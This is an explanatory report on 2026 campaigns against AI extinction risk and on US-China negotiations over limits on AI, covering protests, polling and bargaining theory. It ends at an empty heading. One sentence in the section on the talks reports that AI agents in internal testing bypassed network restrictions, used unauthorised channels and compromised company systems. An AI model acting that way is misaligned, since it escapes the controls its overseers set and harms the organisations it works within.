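# Public Movements Against AI Existential Risk and the Negotiation of Limits on AI

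## The movement, the talks and the two goals

Public movements against AI existential risk are organised campaigns to limit the development of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) because it might destroy humanity. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's prospects, such as a future in which people survive but have lost control of their affairs for good. The campaigners worry most about superintelligence, AI that outperforms the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. Several leading companies openly aim to build it, and the campaigners doubt that anyone could control it.

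The movement took shape in 2023. In March of that year the Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit, published an open letter urging developers to stop training AI for six months, but developers in Silicon Valley carried on, according to Semafor's *New petition calls for ban on AI "superintelligence"* (2025). In September 2026 the United States and China, the two main AI powers, agreed to hold a formal dialogue on the risks, which gave campaigners a negotiation to influence. The two countries' presidents discussed AI again in November.

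### Two goals

One goal of the campaigns is to lower the risk by any route that works, whether national law, the conduct of companies, or public norms about what a decent researcher or investor will take part in. The other is to secure negotiated limits, which are restrictions on AI development that two or more governments or companies accept on condition that the others do too. Many campaigners see negotiated limits as the way to lower the risk. But a movement can achieve either goal without the other, so it is not obvious that one movement can serve both.

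Britain banned human cloning without an international agreement, making it a crime in 2001 to implant a cloned embryo in a woman. United Nations talks on a worldwide treaty against cloning people failed, and in 2005 the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration instead. The British law still lowered the chance of a cloned child being born in Britain. A national ban on training more powerful AI would work in the same way, but an uncontrollable AI built abroad could still kill people in Britain, whereas a cloned child born abroad does the country no harm. A country that bans such training alone removes only its own share of the danger, and less than that if the work moves elsewhere.

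Companies can also change their conduct without a treaty. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a White House accord. *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) describes it as a set of voluntary commitments to safety practices, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists internal controls, audits and board oversight. On 3 December, the companies met US officials and agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and to aim for a board-level review of compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). If the auditors are competent, this may lower the risk somewhat. But these commitments are not negotiated limits, because they concern how a company checks its models and don't restrict what it may build.

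The US-China talks are the opposite case, an agreement that leaves the danger in place. In Shenzhen in November 2026 the two presidents agreed, by the American account, that a human should take part in any major military decision involving AI. That might prevent an accidental war, but it leaves companies in both countries free to train ever more capable models, which is what the campaigners fear. It also wouldn't apply to incidents like the one in July 2026, reported by the Turkish newspaper Yeni Şafak. During internal testing, AI agents bypassed network restrictions, communicated through unauthorised channels and compromised parts of the systems of OpenAI and of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

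The goals can also conflict. A movement that forces its own government to stop has lowered the risk from that country, but it may have given away what the government could have offered in negotiations. A weak agreement can do harm if supporters mistake it for victory and stop campaigning. On the other hand, public pressure may be the reason a government negotiates at all, and politicians who never feel any have little reason to sign an agreement that disadvantages them.

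### The movement

The best-known organisations differ mainly in whom they try to persuade. PauseAI, an international group founded in 2023, organises protests and local chapters. It wants a pause, meaning a halt to the development of more capable general-purpose AI, either temporarily or until stated conditions are met. PauseAI US, a separate organisation, holds protests in the United States and lobbies Congress. ControlAI, a nonprofit based in London, focuses on briefing legislators and asking them for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

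Stop the AI Race first addressed its demand to the heads of the AI companies. Its founder, Michaël Trazzi, is a former AI researcher who went on hunger strike outside Google DeepMind's London office in 2025. The group's single demand, as quoted in Financial Express' *Stop AI Race* (2026), is that the head of every major AI company "must publicly commit to pausing frontier model development" if every other major company in the world credibly does the same. Frontier models are the most capable models at a given time. The demand is conditional, so it does not ask any company to pause unilaterally. Under the group's proposal, people could keep using existing systems, and researchers would turn to narrower applications and to safety, according to Hindustan Times' *Over 200 protesters march to OpenAI, Google DeepMind offices demanding AI regulation*.

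The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), in Berkeley, California, supplies much of the movement's argument. Two of its researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, wrote the bestseller *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose title now appears on placards. In May the institute proposed a draft international agreement modelled on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, according to an Agence France-Presse report on the Greek site enikos.gr.

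In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a 30-word statement for people to sign, which begins "We call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence". The prohibition would stay until there was broad scientific consensus that the work would be done safely and controllably, and strong public support for it. The signers listed in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* are an unusual mix. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who helped to found the field, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff, Barack Obama's national security adviser Susan Rice, and the conservative broadcasters Steve Bannon and Glenn Beck, who were included in an attempt to reach President Trump's supporters. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who also signed, denied that it was a ban in the usual sense and called it a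 demand for adequate safety measures. The statement names no country or mechanism. Either a national law or a treaty could partly meet it, which is perhaps why such different people signed.

Two later appeals are more specific about how to limit AI. YouTube creators launched the Team Human campaign in the autumn of 2026 with support from the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit. Its *Keep Humans in Control of AI* asks for "a global slowdown through international agreements". The campaign advertises creators with more than 300 million combined subscriptions, but Diario TI's *Team Human reúne a creadores de YouTube para pedir límites* (2026) points out that this figure counts neither people nor signatures. The other appeal, *Pacing the Frontier*, is a statement of July 2026 that asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and political tools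 for deliberately slowing AI, but it does not commit anyone to using them. Diario TI found that 1,386 employees of AI companies had signed it by 6 October.

The movement's street protests are still small. In late February 2026 PauseAI marched past the London offices of OpenAI, Meta and Google with Pull the Plug, a new British group that wants citizens' assemblies with legal force to decide how AI develops. Transformer's *'Scream if you want to move slower!'* reported a peak crowd of about 300, while Pull the Plug counted 500 over the whole day. A PauseAI protest the summer before had drawn a few dozen. On 21 November PauseAI UK drew roughly 1,000 people in London, according to ETV Bharat's *One Of The Most Pressing Issues* (2026), but Yeni Şafak reported only "hundreds". Depending on which figure is right, the London crowds had about tripled in nine months or may hardly have grown.

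Protests in San Francisco, where OpenAI and Anthropic are based, have not grown steadily. Trazzi claimed nearly 200 marchers in March and called the march the biggest AI safety protest in US history. In July, Financial Express reported about 400 protesters and Hindustan Times just over 200. Africanews' *Protesters target OpenAI and Anthropic in San Francisco over AI safety fears* (2026) reported dozens on 17 September. About 150 people came on 14 November, the day for which Stop the AI Race had announced rallies in some 20 cities. The group had started by asking company heads for a promise, but the November crowd wanted Trump and the Chinese leader Xi Jinping, who were to meet five days later, to negotiate a treaty against superintelligence.

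Not everyone at these marches comes because of extinction risk. At the February march, Transformer found that the environment was one of the most prominent concerns, and met illustrators angry that AI companies had taken their work. Pull the Plug's next London march, on 5 December, called for tighter regulation and a pause in building data centres. People who march about water use or jobs add to the pressure on politicians, but they may not care whether Washington and Beijing ever sign an agreement.

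### The talks

Trump and Xi met three times in 2026: in Beijing in May, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November. The present framework comes from the Washington summit, where the two governments agreed to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with a meeting by November, and to open a channel for communicating about serious incidents. Some people have likened the channel to the Cold War "red telephone", but Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would count or what each side would have to tell the other.

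The White House also announced that both sides would call the technology "super intelligence", or SI. Trump prefers the term because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake. The US government now uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, so an official who promises a dialogue on it may be referring to chatbots or drones rather than the machine that campaigners want to prohibit.

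On the day the summit's results came out, Trump told reporters that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He said that the United States was ahead by a year or more and that China wanted to stop US progress because of that lead.

Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent leads the American side of the dialogue. On 10 November he said he hoped the two countries would share good practice in testing advanced models before release and in keeping human judgment in command, and would alert each other to serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such exchanges could make each country's models safer without requiring either side to give anything up.

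Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its chip restrictions. The new rule increased scrutiny of processor exports to several countries and curbed Chinese companies' remote access to AI chips and servers, which they had been renting in data centres abroad. According to a Bloomberg report in Mint, the Treasury and the National Security Council directed and wrote the rule, so Bessent's department was preparing the dialogue and the restrictions at the same time. China's foreign and commerce ministries both objected, as Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026) noted, and the commerce ministry threatened countermeasures, according to The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*.

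In Shenzhen on 19 November, Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). Xi, by contrast, said the United States and China should coordinate against the safety risks of AI and make sure it always stays under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026).

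Only the American side announced the agreement on military AI, which it did the next day. Bessent told CNBC that both presidents wanted a human involved before any major military operation and that this had "nothing to do with competition", according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. The Chinese account of the meeting mentions human control of AI but no limits on military systems, as Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* pointed out. The same article notes that Xi and President Biden reached a narrower agreement in November 2024 that humans must keep the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither government has explained how the new understanding would work or who would check compliance, according to TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*.

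On the same day, 20 November, Trump told reporters that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails" because super intelligence "may be too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) called this a new move from a president who had always argued that regulation would help China win. Trump gave no details of what the guardrails would be, when the two sides would negotiate them or how they would apply.

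At the start of December 2026, the two governments had a dialogue, an incident channel, an understanding about military decisions and a promise of guardrails. They had announced no pause, no ceiling on the size or capability of new models, and no way for each party to verify that the other was keeping its word. There were therefore no negotiated limits on AI development by the definition above. The next chance to agree on some is the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, which Trump has said Xi will attend, according to AiF's *Трамп заявил, что Си Цзиньпин посетит саммит G20 в Майами* (2026).

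### Why rivals who fear the same outcome still race

Two leaders who both worry publicly about AI can go on competing to build it without either being reckless. Imagine two companies that each believe superintelligence might kill everyone. If its rival carries on, a company that stops would leave most of the danger in place and lose its customers and its say in how people build the technology. If the rival stops, carrying on would bring an enormous lead, and a company that trusts its own caution may think the remaining risk worth taking. Carrying on looks better to each company in both cases, so both end up facing a danger that each would have given up a lot to avoid.

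According to enikos.gr, Zack M. Davis, a former software engineer who attended the November protest in San Francisco, said that if only Anthropic slows down, OpenAI gains the lead, and if only the United States slows down, China does.

Some participants seem to be in a milder version of this trap: they would rather stop together than race, and they carry on only because they cannot be sure the others would stop. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, answered "I think so" when a collective pause came up in a January interview, according to Financial Express, and the employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* want a way to slow down that does not depend on one company going first. For people in this position, trustworthy verification might be enough. A government that would cheat even if it knew its rival was being honest would also have to expect to lose something by cheating. It is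 hard to tell from outside which description fits Washington and Beijing, since a government has reason to sound reluctant to race in either case.

Fear of AI can speed up the race to build it. After Shenzhen, Bessent argued that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models. The more powerful AI looks, the more alarming it is that the other side might have it first. Campaigns therefore have to do more than convince officials of the danger, because a convinced official may conclude that the country must hurry.

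A country's place in the race also matters. If the United States stopped alone, it would lose its lead. If the United States and China both stopped training new models, the gap would stay roughly the same. Under a ceiling on capability, the country behind could keep training until it reached the ceiling. In his remark about brakes, Trump did not distinguish between these cases and took the whole idea of slowing down as a Chinese attempt to catch up.

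## How public concern becomes pressure, and what it can change without a treaty

When Trump refused to put brakes on AI in September 2026, 67% of American adults already disapproved of how he was handling it, according to a poll by the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). He could refuse anyway because people who disapprove in a poll may never raise AI with a politician or base their vote on it.

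### From worry to a changed decision

PauseAI has published its own account of how a worried public might lead an official to act. *Existential AI safety needs an effective social movement. PauseAI is building it* (da Rui and Fournes, 2026) describes an imaginary member of the European Parliament who hears an expert's briefing on catastrophic AI risk and more or less believes it. She does nothing, because acting would mean fighting an industry that her own government is courting for investment, and her constituents write to her about other things. In a second version, the briefing is no better, but for six months she has been hearing from voters who care about AI and will remember it at the next election, which makes it politically possible for her to act.

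The story has a real counterpart. At a conference that PauseAI held in the European Parliament in February 2026, the member Saskia Bricmont agreed with the group's position but asked for more public support, according to PauseAI. Such a request can also be a polite way to avoid making a commitment. But a volunteer in Australia, commenting on the article, similarly reported that a politician's staff had said no constituent had ever raised AI with them. The volunteer found this hard to believe, since four fifths of people in surveys were worried about it.

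The account has five steps. People become concerned. The concern becomes salient, meaning that it matters to them when they vote or act. An organisation gives them something to do together. Their actions add up to a signal that politicians can count. A politician who would have lost by acting then expects to lose less, or even to gain.

Salience, or how much an issue affects people's votes, can matter more than the size of the majority. Suppose that 65% of the 300,000 voters in a district want AI to slow down and 15% want it to speed up. If one in 200 of those who want it slower would switch candidates over the issue, a candidate who ignores them loses 975 votes. If one in 20 of those who want it faster would switch, perhaps because their jobs depend on the industry, a candidate who sides with the majority loses 2,250 votes. A candidate who cares only about winning would therefore side with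 the 15%.

Conviction alone doesn't bring people out either. Da Rui and Fournes cite the sociologist Doug McAdam's research on Freedom Summer, the 1964 campaign to register Black voters in Mississippi. All the applicants believed in the cause, and those who went differed from those who withdrew mainly in knowing other participants and having organised before. PauseAI therefore puts its effort into local groups and into organisers who train other organisers. By mid-2026 it had national groups in more than fifteen countries, and about 200 people a month were applying to volunteer. It had run on less than $600,000 since 2023.

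PauseAI takes its idea of a good signal from Charles Tilly, a scholar of social movements, who argued that a movement makes an impression on political leaders by showing worthiness, unity, numbers and commitment. Roughly, participants should seem worth listening to, want the same thing, be numerous, and be willing to make sacrifices for their cause. The movement against AI risk does better on worthiness and commitment than on numbers. In Germany, 152 professors signed a PauseAI statement calling for red lines on AI, and one volunteer gave up a software job to campaign full time, but the movement's largest march so far, in London on 21 November 2026, drew roughly 1,000 people by the higher of two press counts.

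Even supporters disagree about how united the movement is. Da Rui and Fournes wrote that people who joined the February march in London because of present-day harms "converged on the pause ask of their own accord" at the citizens' assembly afterwards. An attendee replied that nobody had converged on anything, and said that tables of about eight people had listed their worries, while the organisers had settled on the demand for a pause before the march began. A director of PauseAI Australia estimated that about half of the people who join care much less about extinction than about other risks or grievances.

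### Agreement and salience in the polls

A large and fairly steady majority of Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. In February 2026, 63% of adults said so and 19% said the pace was about right, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). AP-NORC's September poll found 64% saying "too fast", and eight in ten wanted the government to make keeping AI under human control a priority (Labow, 2026, *Most adults think AI is developing too fast*). The two polls are not quite comparable, since 16% of Pew's respondents were unsure and almost none of AP-NORC's were. Still, the figure seems to have hardly changed over seven months of alarming news.

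Support for a pause depends much more on the question asked. In the summer of 2025 the polling company Verasight asked 1,509 adults about a temporary pause on AI systems "that can outperform humans at most tasks" until stronger regulations were in place. The question presented the pause as a proposal from "some experts". Verasight's *A temporary pause on more powerful AI systems has broad support* reports 67% in favour, 16% against and 17% unsure.

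The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for such limits, got a similar result that autumn. In its *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*, 64% of respondents wanted an "immediate pause" on advanced AI until developers had proved it safe, and 73% wanted slow, heavily regulated development. At least 37% must have endorsed both, and some of them probably did not take "pause" to mean a complete halt.

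A year later Politico asked a plainer question, whether to pause AI development to reduce the risks or let it continue. Of the 2,064 adults who answered online between 13 and 15 September 2026, 48% chose the pause, 31% chose to continue and 22% did not know, according to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026). Asked about the risk that AI would destroy humanity, 17% thought it almost certain to happen, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. So at least 15% of the sample thought the risk was moderate or higher but did not choose a pause.

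In a YouGov and CBS poll of 2,051 adults that same week, most wanted AI to slow down and very few wanted it to stop, but most also thought that the United States must develop AI faster than China (CBS News, *Will AI harm humans?*, 2026). Both can happen only if China slows down too. The public's wishes therefore fit an agreement with China better than they fit a halt by one country, though probably few respondents had worked this out.

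The AI Policy Institute, a think tank that polls on AI, surveyed 1,007 likely voters in June 2026 and varied the wording of its questions to see whether the answers changed. Its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) found that a majority favoured measures for deploying AI safely over either an outright ban or leaving companies alone. Campaigns that say two thirds of Americans want a pause are citing the questions most favourable to that answer.

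Few voters name AI when asked an open question about which issue they want candidates to discuss. In July 2026, *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026) asked 2,779 registered voters to say in their own words which one issue they would most like to hear candidates for Congress talk about. Of these voters, 29% named economic issues, 9% government ethics and reform, 7% immigration and 5% healthcare, while fewer than 4% named AI. Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026) found a similar view among senior congressional staffers in April, when only 6% put AI or data centres among the three issues that would matter most to voters, against 93% for inflation and the cost of living. On election day in November, about four in ten voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and three in ten named the state of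 democracy, according to PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026).

Extinction also ranks low among people's worries about AI itself. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* describes a 2025 survey by Seismic in which extinction came last in every demographic group.

Widespread worry about superintelligence has led to little voting, but data centres have become an election issue. They were a major factor for over half of voters in the November elections, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026), and majorities in every Senate battleground opposed having one nearby. The CBS figure isn't comparable with Pew's, because more issues will count as "a major factor" than as the single most important one. Sherrod Brown, who won a Senate seat in Ohio, and Gina Hinojosa, who won the governorship of Texas, both made data centres central to their campaigns.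 Data centres may influence more votes than superintelligence because they are built in specific places, where they have neighbours and where local officials can refuse a permit.

### Evidence that protest changes votes

It is hard to show that a protest changed anything, because large protests happen where opinion is already moving. *Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used the weather to get around this problem. On 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns are due, a new conservative movement called the Tea Party held rallies across the country against taxes and government spending. Between 440,000 and 810,000 people came, but attendance was much lower in counties where it rained. Once researchers account for how likely rain is in each place at that time of year, whether it rained that day is unrelated to local politics. The rainy counties can therefore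 be used to estimate what would have happened in the dry ones if their rallies had been smaller.

The dry counties ended up with stronger local Tea Party groups, more support for the movement's positions and more Republican votes in the 2010 House elections. Sitting members of Congress whose districts had large rallies also voted more conservatively afterwards. Each additional protester produced an estimated 7 to 14 additional Republican votes, far more than the protesters could have cast themselves.

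That ratio is the least certain part of the study because it depends on the assumption that rain mattered only by keeping people at home. If wet rallies also looked worse on television, that explains some of the effect, and each protester had less influence than the ratio suggests. The finding that dry weather helped the movement does not depend on this assumption.

The Tea Party study's multiplier of 14 is a poor guide to the effect of AI protests. Tea Party supporters had a party to vote for, but Daniller and colleagues found that 51% of American adults agree with neither party on AI. The Tea Party also rallied in hundreds of places at once, while AI protests cluster in London and San Francisco. Many Republicans already favoured the direction in which the Tea Party pushed them, but AI protesters are asking politicians to take on an industry that both parties want to attract. The study also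 compares larger rallies with smaller ones within a mass movement, so it doesn't show how large a movement must be before politicians notice it at all.

The effect lasted because people who turned up on a dry day went on to build local groups, and this is the part that applies best to the AI movement. In a small example from PauseAI, about eighty people attended a training conference in Brussels, and within weeks some of them had founded PauseAI Belgium.

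An experiment in Michigan is more encouraging for a small movement. Bergan and Cole (2015), in *Call Your Legislator*, randomly chose which state legislators would receive calls from constituents in favour of an anti-bullying bill. The calls made legislators about 12 percentage points more likely to support the bill. A few calls from constituents can evidently matter when a legislator has little reason to say no. But AI companies and their investors spend millions on politics, and no industry was spending that much to defeat the anti-bullying bill.

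### What pressure has changed so far

The AI industry's best-known defeat in Congress came on 1 July 2025, when the Senate voted 99-1 to remove a provision from Trump's budget bill that would have blocked states from regulating AI. The House of Representatives had wanted the block to last ten years. In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy writer Leicht credits public opposition, which Steve Bannon and the Republican senator Marsha Blackburn used to put pressure on their own side. He calls PauseAI's contribution tiny beside Bannon's. Governors and state attorneys general from both parties also objected, since they stood to lose powers. The margin overstates the opposition, because Ted Cruz, the provision's main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it once it was clear it would fail.

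So the vote is good evidence that public feeling can beat the AI industry, but not that the movement against existential risk can. Voters have not changed their minds since. The AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* reports that in June 2026 only 16% wanted to bar states from regulating AI, while 70% wanted states to keep at least some authority.

The vote left states free to act, and California in September 2025 and New York in December passed laws that require the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents. Neither law limits what a company may build. People worried about catastrophic risk played a large part in both, but mostly as professional advocates who helped draft the bills and argued for them in the state capitals, rather than as marchers. Also in December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws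 in court.

The movement's influence is easier to trace in Congress, but it has produced less there. Transformer reported that Senator Bernie Sanders met Yudkowsky and Soares at MIRI's offices in February 2026. In September he proposed a bill to ban the development of superintelligence. Trump rejected the idea. Sanders seems to have adopted Yudkowsky and Soares's argument without public pressure.

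Governments can also act against AI companies without public pressure. In 2026 the Trump administration banned Fable, an Anthropic model, and a commenter from CeSIA, a French AI safety centre, pointed out to PauseAI that no visible constituency had asked for the ban. Fournes conceded that policymakers sometimes act without one. But he argued that no official will keep up a lasting international pause without public backing, because it goes against both a powerful industry and the government's wish for supremacy. He added that an executive can quickly impose a measure, but a later one can reverse it.

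The record of insiders supports his last point. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* lists what experts won in government without a mass movement, including President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI and testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act. Trump rescinded the order, and the EU has since delayed and weakened key parts of the act. But popular support has not been enough either. *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, notes that 89% of Britons want an independent AI regulator with real powers, yet a British AI bill has stalled. Polls keep finding broad majorities like this one, but they carry little weight at elections.

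PauseAI's best claim to have changed something involves Google DeepMind. In 2025 PauseAI's British chapter published an open letter to Demis Hassabis, which 60 policymakers signed. Press coverage of the letter revealed that the company had not let Britain's AI Security Institute test Gemini 2.5 Pro before release. A couple of months later, the institute got early access to Gemini 3 Pro. Google may have intended this anyway, but pressure has a good chance of working when a demand is specific, embarrassing and easy to meet, as this one was.

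In November 2026, the American consumer-rights group Public Citizen and other nonprofits sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco to block further development of the most advanced models, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026). The plaintiffs rely on California's laws against unfair business practices and quote company leaders' warnings that the technology could threaten humanity.

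Public Citizen's *AI Polling Memo* (April 2026) includes a finding that 76% of voters prefer a local candidate who supports regulating AI because the risks are so large. But judges should not decide cases by public opinion, and a lawsuit needs a legal claim and evidence more than it needs public support. The movement helped make extinction something a mainstream consumer group would sue over, while the companies themselves supplied the most quotable evidence. If the plaintiffs won, the order would bind American companies but not Chinese ones.

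### The charge of manufactured support

Organising people can make their support look less genuine. Leicht argues that a politician who hears from 5,000 people worried about AI treats them as a sign of a much wider mood, rather than as 5,000 votes to win. If it turns out that a well-funded group recruited them and told them whom to call, their calls are weak evidence of what anyone else thinks. In Leicht's view, the opposition to the 2025 provision worked because senators believed it was genuine and the other side had no answer to it. Officials in the Trump administration already trace the money behind AI safety advocacy and readily dismiss views they can link to its major funders. Once they learn of efforts to build a movement, they may also dismiss people who called of their own accord.

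PauseAI replies that organising people doesn't make their opinions fake. Fournes says that concentrated interests organise themselves, while an interest spread thinly over the whole public needs somebody to organise it. He thinks the polls show that the constituency already exists. Da Rui and Fournes add that representatives judge constituents' letters by how many people wrote and how much effort they made, not by the prose.

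This works as a defence of the claim that the public is concerned, which any politician can check against polls that PauseAI did not pay for. It works less well for the claim that the issue matters to people when they vote. Polls show that few people base their vote on AI, so a politician who receives many messages saying otherwise has reason to ask who arranged them.

PauseAI's tools make that question harder to answer. Activoice, which it introduced in 2026, lets a supporter send a personalised email to a representative in under a minute. Da Rui and Fournes value letters because the writers have taken time to find out whom to contact and think about what to say, but Activoice does most of that work for them. A campaign around the AI summit in India produced thousands of emails to representatives in fourteen countries, but an office that recognises the pattern can discount them. Subscriptions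 and in-person visits are harder to fake and much rarer. PauseAI France, the strongest chapter, has a little over a hundred paying members.

The industry faces the same accusation. PauseAI's *Investigation reveals AI is being used to smear safety advocates* relays a report by the outlet Model Republic about Acutus, a website that criticises states for regulating AI and accused safety advocates of extremism. Model Republic named OpenAI as the site's likely backer. Leading the Future, a network of political committees funded by AI investors and executives, has reported raising more than $75 million, over a hundred times PauseAI's three-year budget. The industry can influence politicians without appearing to have spontaneous public support, because it can offer them campaign money and investment. PauseAI can offer neither, so it loses more when politicians stop believing that its supporters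 speak for other voters.

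## How pressure at home changes a negotiation abroad

A leader who negotiates limits on AI has to satisfy both the foreign government and whoever could block the deal at home. The political scientist Robert Putnam called this a two-level game in *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (1988). When the other government demands a concession that voters oppose, or objects to a promise that pleases them, the leader may have to risk losing either the agreement or the next election.

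Approval at home can take many forms. A treaty needs the votes of two thirds of the US Senate, but Putnam also counts a deal as rejected if the people who have to carry it out refuse. Trade unions do this when they won't cooperate with an austerity programme that their government has agreed with its creditors. By the same reasoning, AI companies have a say in any limit on training because they run the data centres.

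A government's acceptable range, which Putnam calls its win-set, is the set of agreements it could get approved at home. Two governments can reach a deal only where their ranges overlap. People at home compare a proposed deal with having no deal, rather than with the deal they would like best, so the range depends on how bad they think no deal would be. Someone who expects failed talks to end in extinction will accept far more restrictions than someone who expects another year of better chatbots.

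A movement can influence a negotiation without majority support. At a summit in Bonn in 1978, West Germany promised to stimulate its economy and the United States promised to lift price controls on domestic oil. Putnam found that in each country a powerful minority already wanted what foreign governments were demanding but could not win the argument alone. Chancellor Helmut Schmidt, who privately favoured the stimulus, posed as reluctant and "let himself be pushed". American officials who want slower AI development could use a Chinese demand in the same way. But Putnam expected foreign pressure to backfire more often when it comes from an adversary, and Trump already describes slowing down as something China wants.

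### Widening and narrowing the range

The strictness of a deal can be rated from 0, no limits on AI, to 10, a complete halt with inspectors in every large data centre. Suppose country A could get only deals from 0 to 3 approved at home, because its industry would block anything stricter. Country B would accept deals from 2 to 6, because it sees no point in a weaker deal and thinks a stricter one too costly. Both countries could then accept only deals between 2 and 3.

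Now a movement in A wins over enough voters to raise A's ceiling from 3 to 6. The overlap grows to 2-6, so a deal is easier to find and can be twice as strict as before. The higher ceiling also makes a deal at 3 less likely to collapse after the signing. A government may sincerely promise something and then fail to get it through at home, which Putnam calls involuntary defection to distinguish it from cheating. Under the old ceiling, a deal at 3 would have failed this way if a few legislators had changed their minds, but now it has support to spare.

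But A's negotiator can no longer refuse a demand for 5 by saying that it would fail at home, which was true while the ceiling was 3. *An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), explains why that reply is powerful, using the example of a buyer who gains by giving up the freedom to pay more. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to the buyer, who makes a binding bet to forfeit $5,000 if the price goes above $16,000. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000, which is more than the house is worth, so a seller who knows about the bet has to take $16,000 or lose the sale.

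A legislature or a mobilized public can help a government in a negotiation the way the bet helps the buyer. During the Panama Canal talks in the 1970s, the US Secretary of State repeatedly warned the Panamanians that any treaty would need the votes of 67 senators. According to Putnam, diplomats from an entrenched dictatorship can't make such a claim as believably.

Campaigners in A may be glad that their negotiator has lost the excuse, since they wanted a stricter deal. But losing it could hurt their country on other matters in the talks, such as whose data centres inspectors visit first or what happens to the restrictions on chip exports. If B knows that voters in A are desperate for an agreement, it can ask for more in return. Putnam gives the example of the Vietnam War, when discontent in the United States affected the terms its negotiators reached in Paris.

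Suppose instead that the movement raises the ceiling to 6 and also persuades its supporters to reject anything below 4 as a sham. The possible deals are now 4-6, so A will get a strict deal or none. The negotiator is again constrained, but this time the constraint helps the campaigners, because B can't hold out for a 2 that would fail in A. This is risky because nobody knows B's range exactly. If B's true ceiling was 3.5, the movement has prevented a deal that would otherwise have been possible. If the movement insists on at least 7, no deal is possible even with B's ceiling at 6.

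A small group of legislators who prefer a strict deal but would accept a weak one can determine which deals can pass. In an example adapted from Putnam, 45% of legislators would accept only a weak deal, 45% would accept only a strict one, and 10% prefer the strict deal but would accept either. Either deal could pass with 55% of the vote. If campaigners persuade the 10% to refuse weak deals, only the strict one can pass. Where approval takes two thirds, as for a treaty in the US Senate, neither deal can pass unless some of the legislators who would accept only one deal become willing to accept the other.

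### Whether tied hands help

The evidence for Schelling's idea is mixed. Meunier attributes the European Union's frequent successes in trade talks with the United States to institutions that restrict what its negotiators may concede. But Humphreys points out in *Strategic Ratification* that a narrower range of acceptable deals can exclude good outcomes as well as bad ones. In Humphreys's model, people at home can turn down a tolerable deal in the hope of a better one, and the need for their approval nearly always helps the negotiator. The exception is when the negotiators are very impatient and the thing they are dividing is hard to split. Talks about superintelligence might well meet both conditions if leaders think superintelligence is close and see little room between building it and not building it.

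Both sides can also limit what they are free to concede. *International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar, 2001) presents a model in which a tightly constrained negotiator facing a loosely constrained one gets a better deal than if neither were constrained. But the result can reverse when the sides are unsure of each other's constraints. Such uncertainty is normal in practice. Putnam reports that the negotiators at Bonn usually misjudged each other's domestic politics, even though they were allies.

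Voters may also forgive a leader who backs down. A doctoral dissertation, *Domestic Politics and International Bargaining*, combines a model with a survey experiment and finds that public promises bind leaders less when the issue is complex and the stakes are high. Because an agreement on AI would meet both conditions, a president might be able to break a promise never to slow American AI, sign a limit, and survive politically, but might also be able to drop a promise to reach a treaty.

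According to *In the Shadow of Elections* (2023), hawks can bargain harder than doves over an existing agreement because their threat to walk away is believable. When voters choose leaders for how well they will bargain in future, this advantage can lead a hawk to reject a deal that would benefit both countries, presumably because settling the dispute would give voters less reason to keep a tough bargainer in office.

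A wide range of acceptable deals is no use if the leader refuses to sign one. In 1919 perhaps 80% of the American public and of the Senate would have accepted the Versailles Treaty with certain reservations, and Britain and France would have accepted the reservations. President Woodrow Wilson rejected them, and the Senate never ratified the treaty. A movement that wins over the public and Congress may still be blocked by a president who has ruled out limits on AI, unless refusing a deal would endanger the president's own position.

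### A race with political costs

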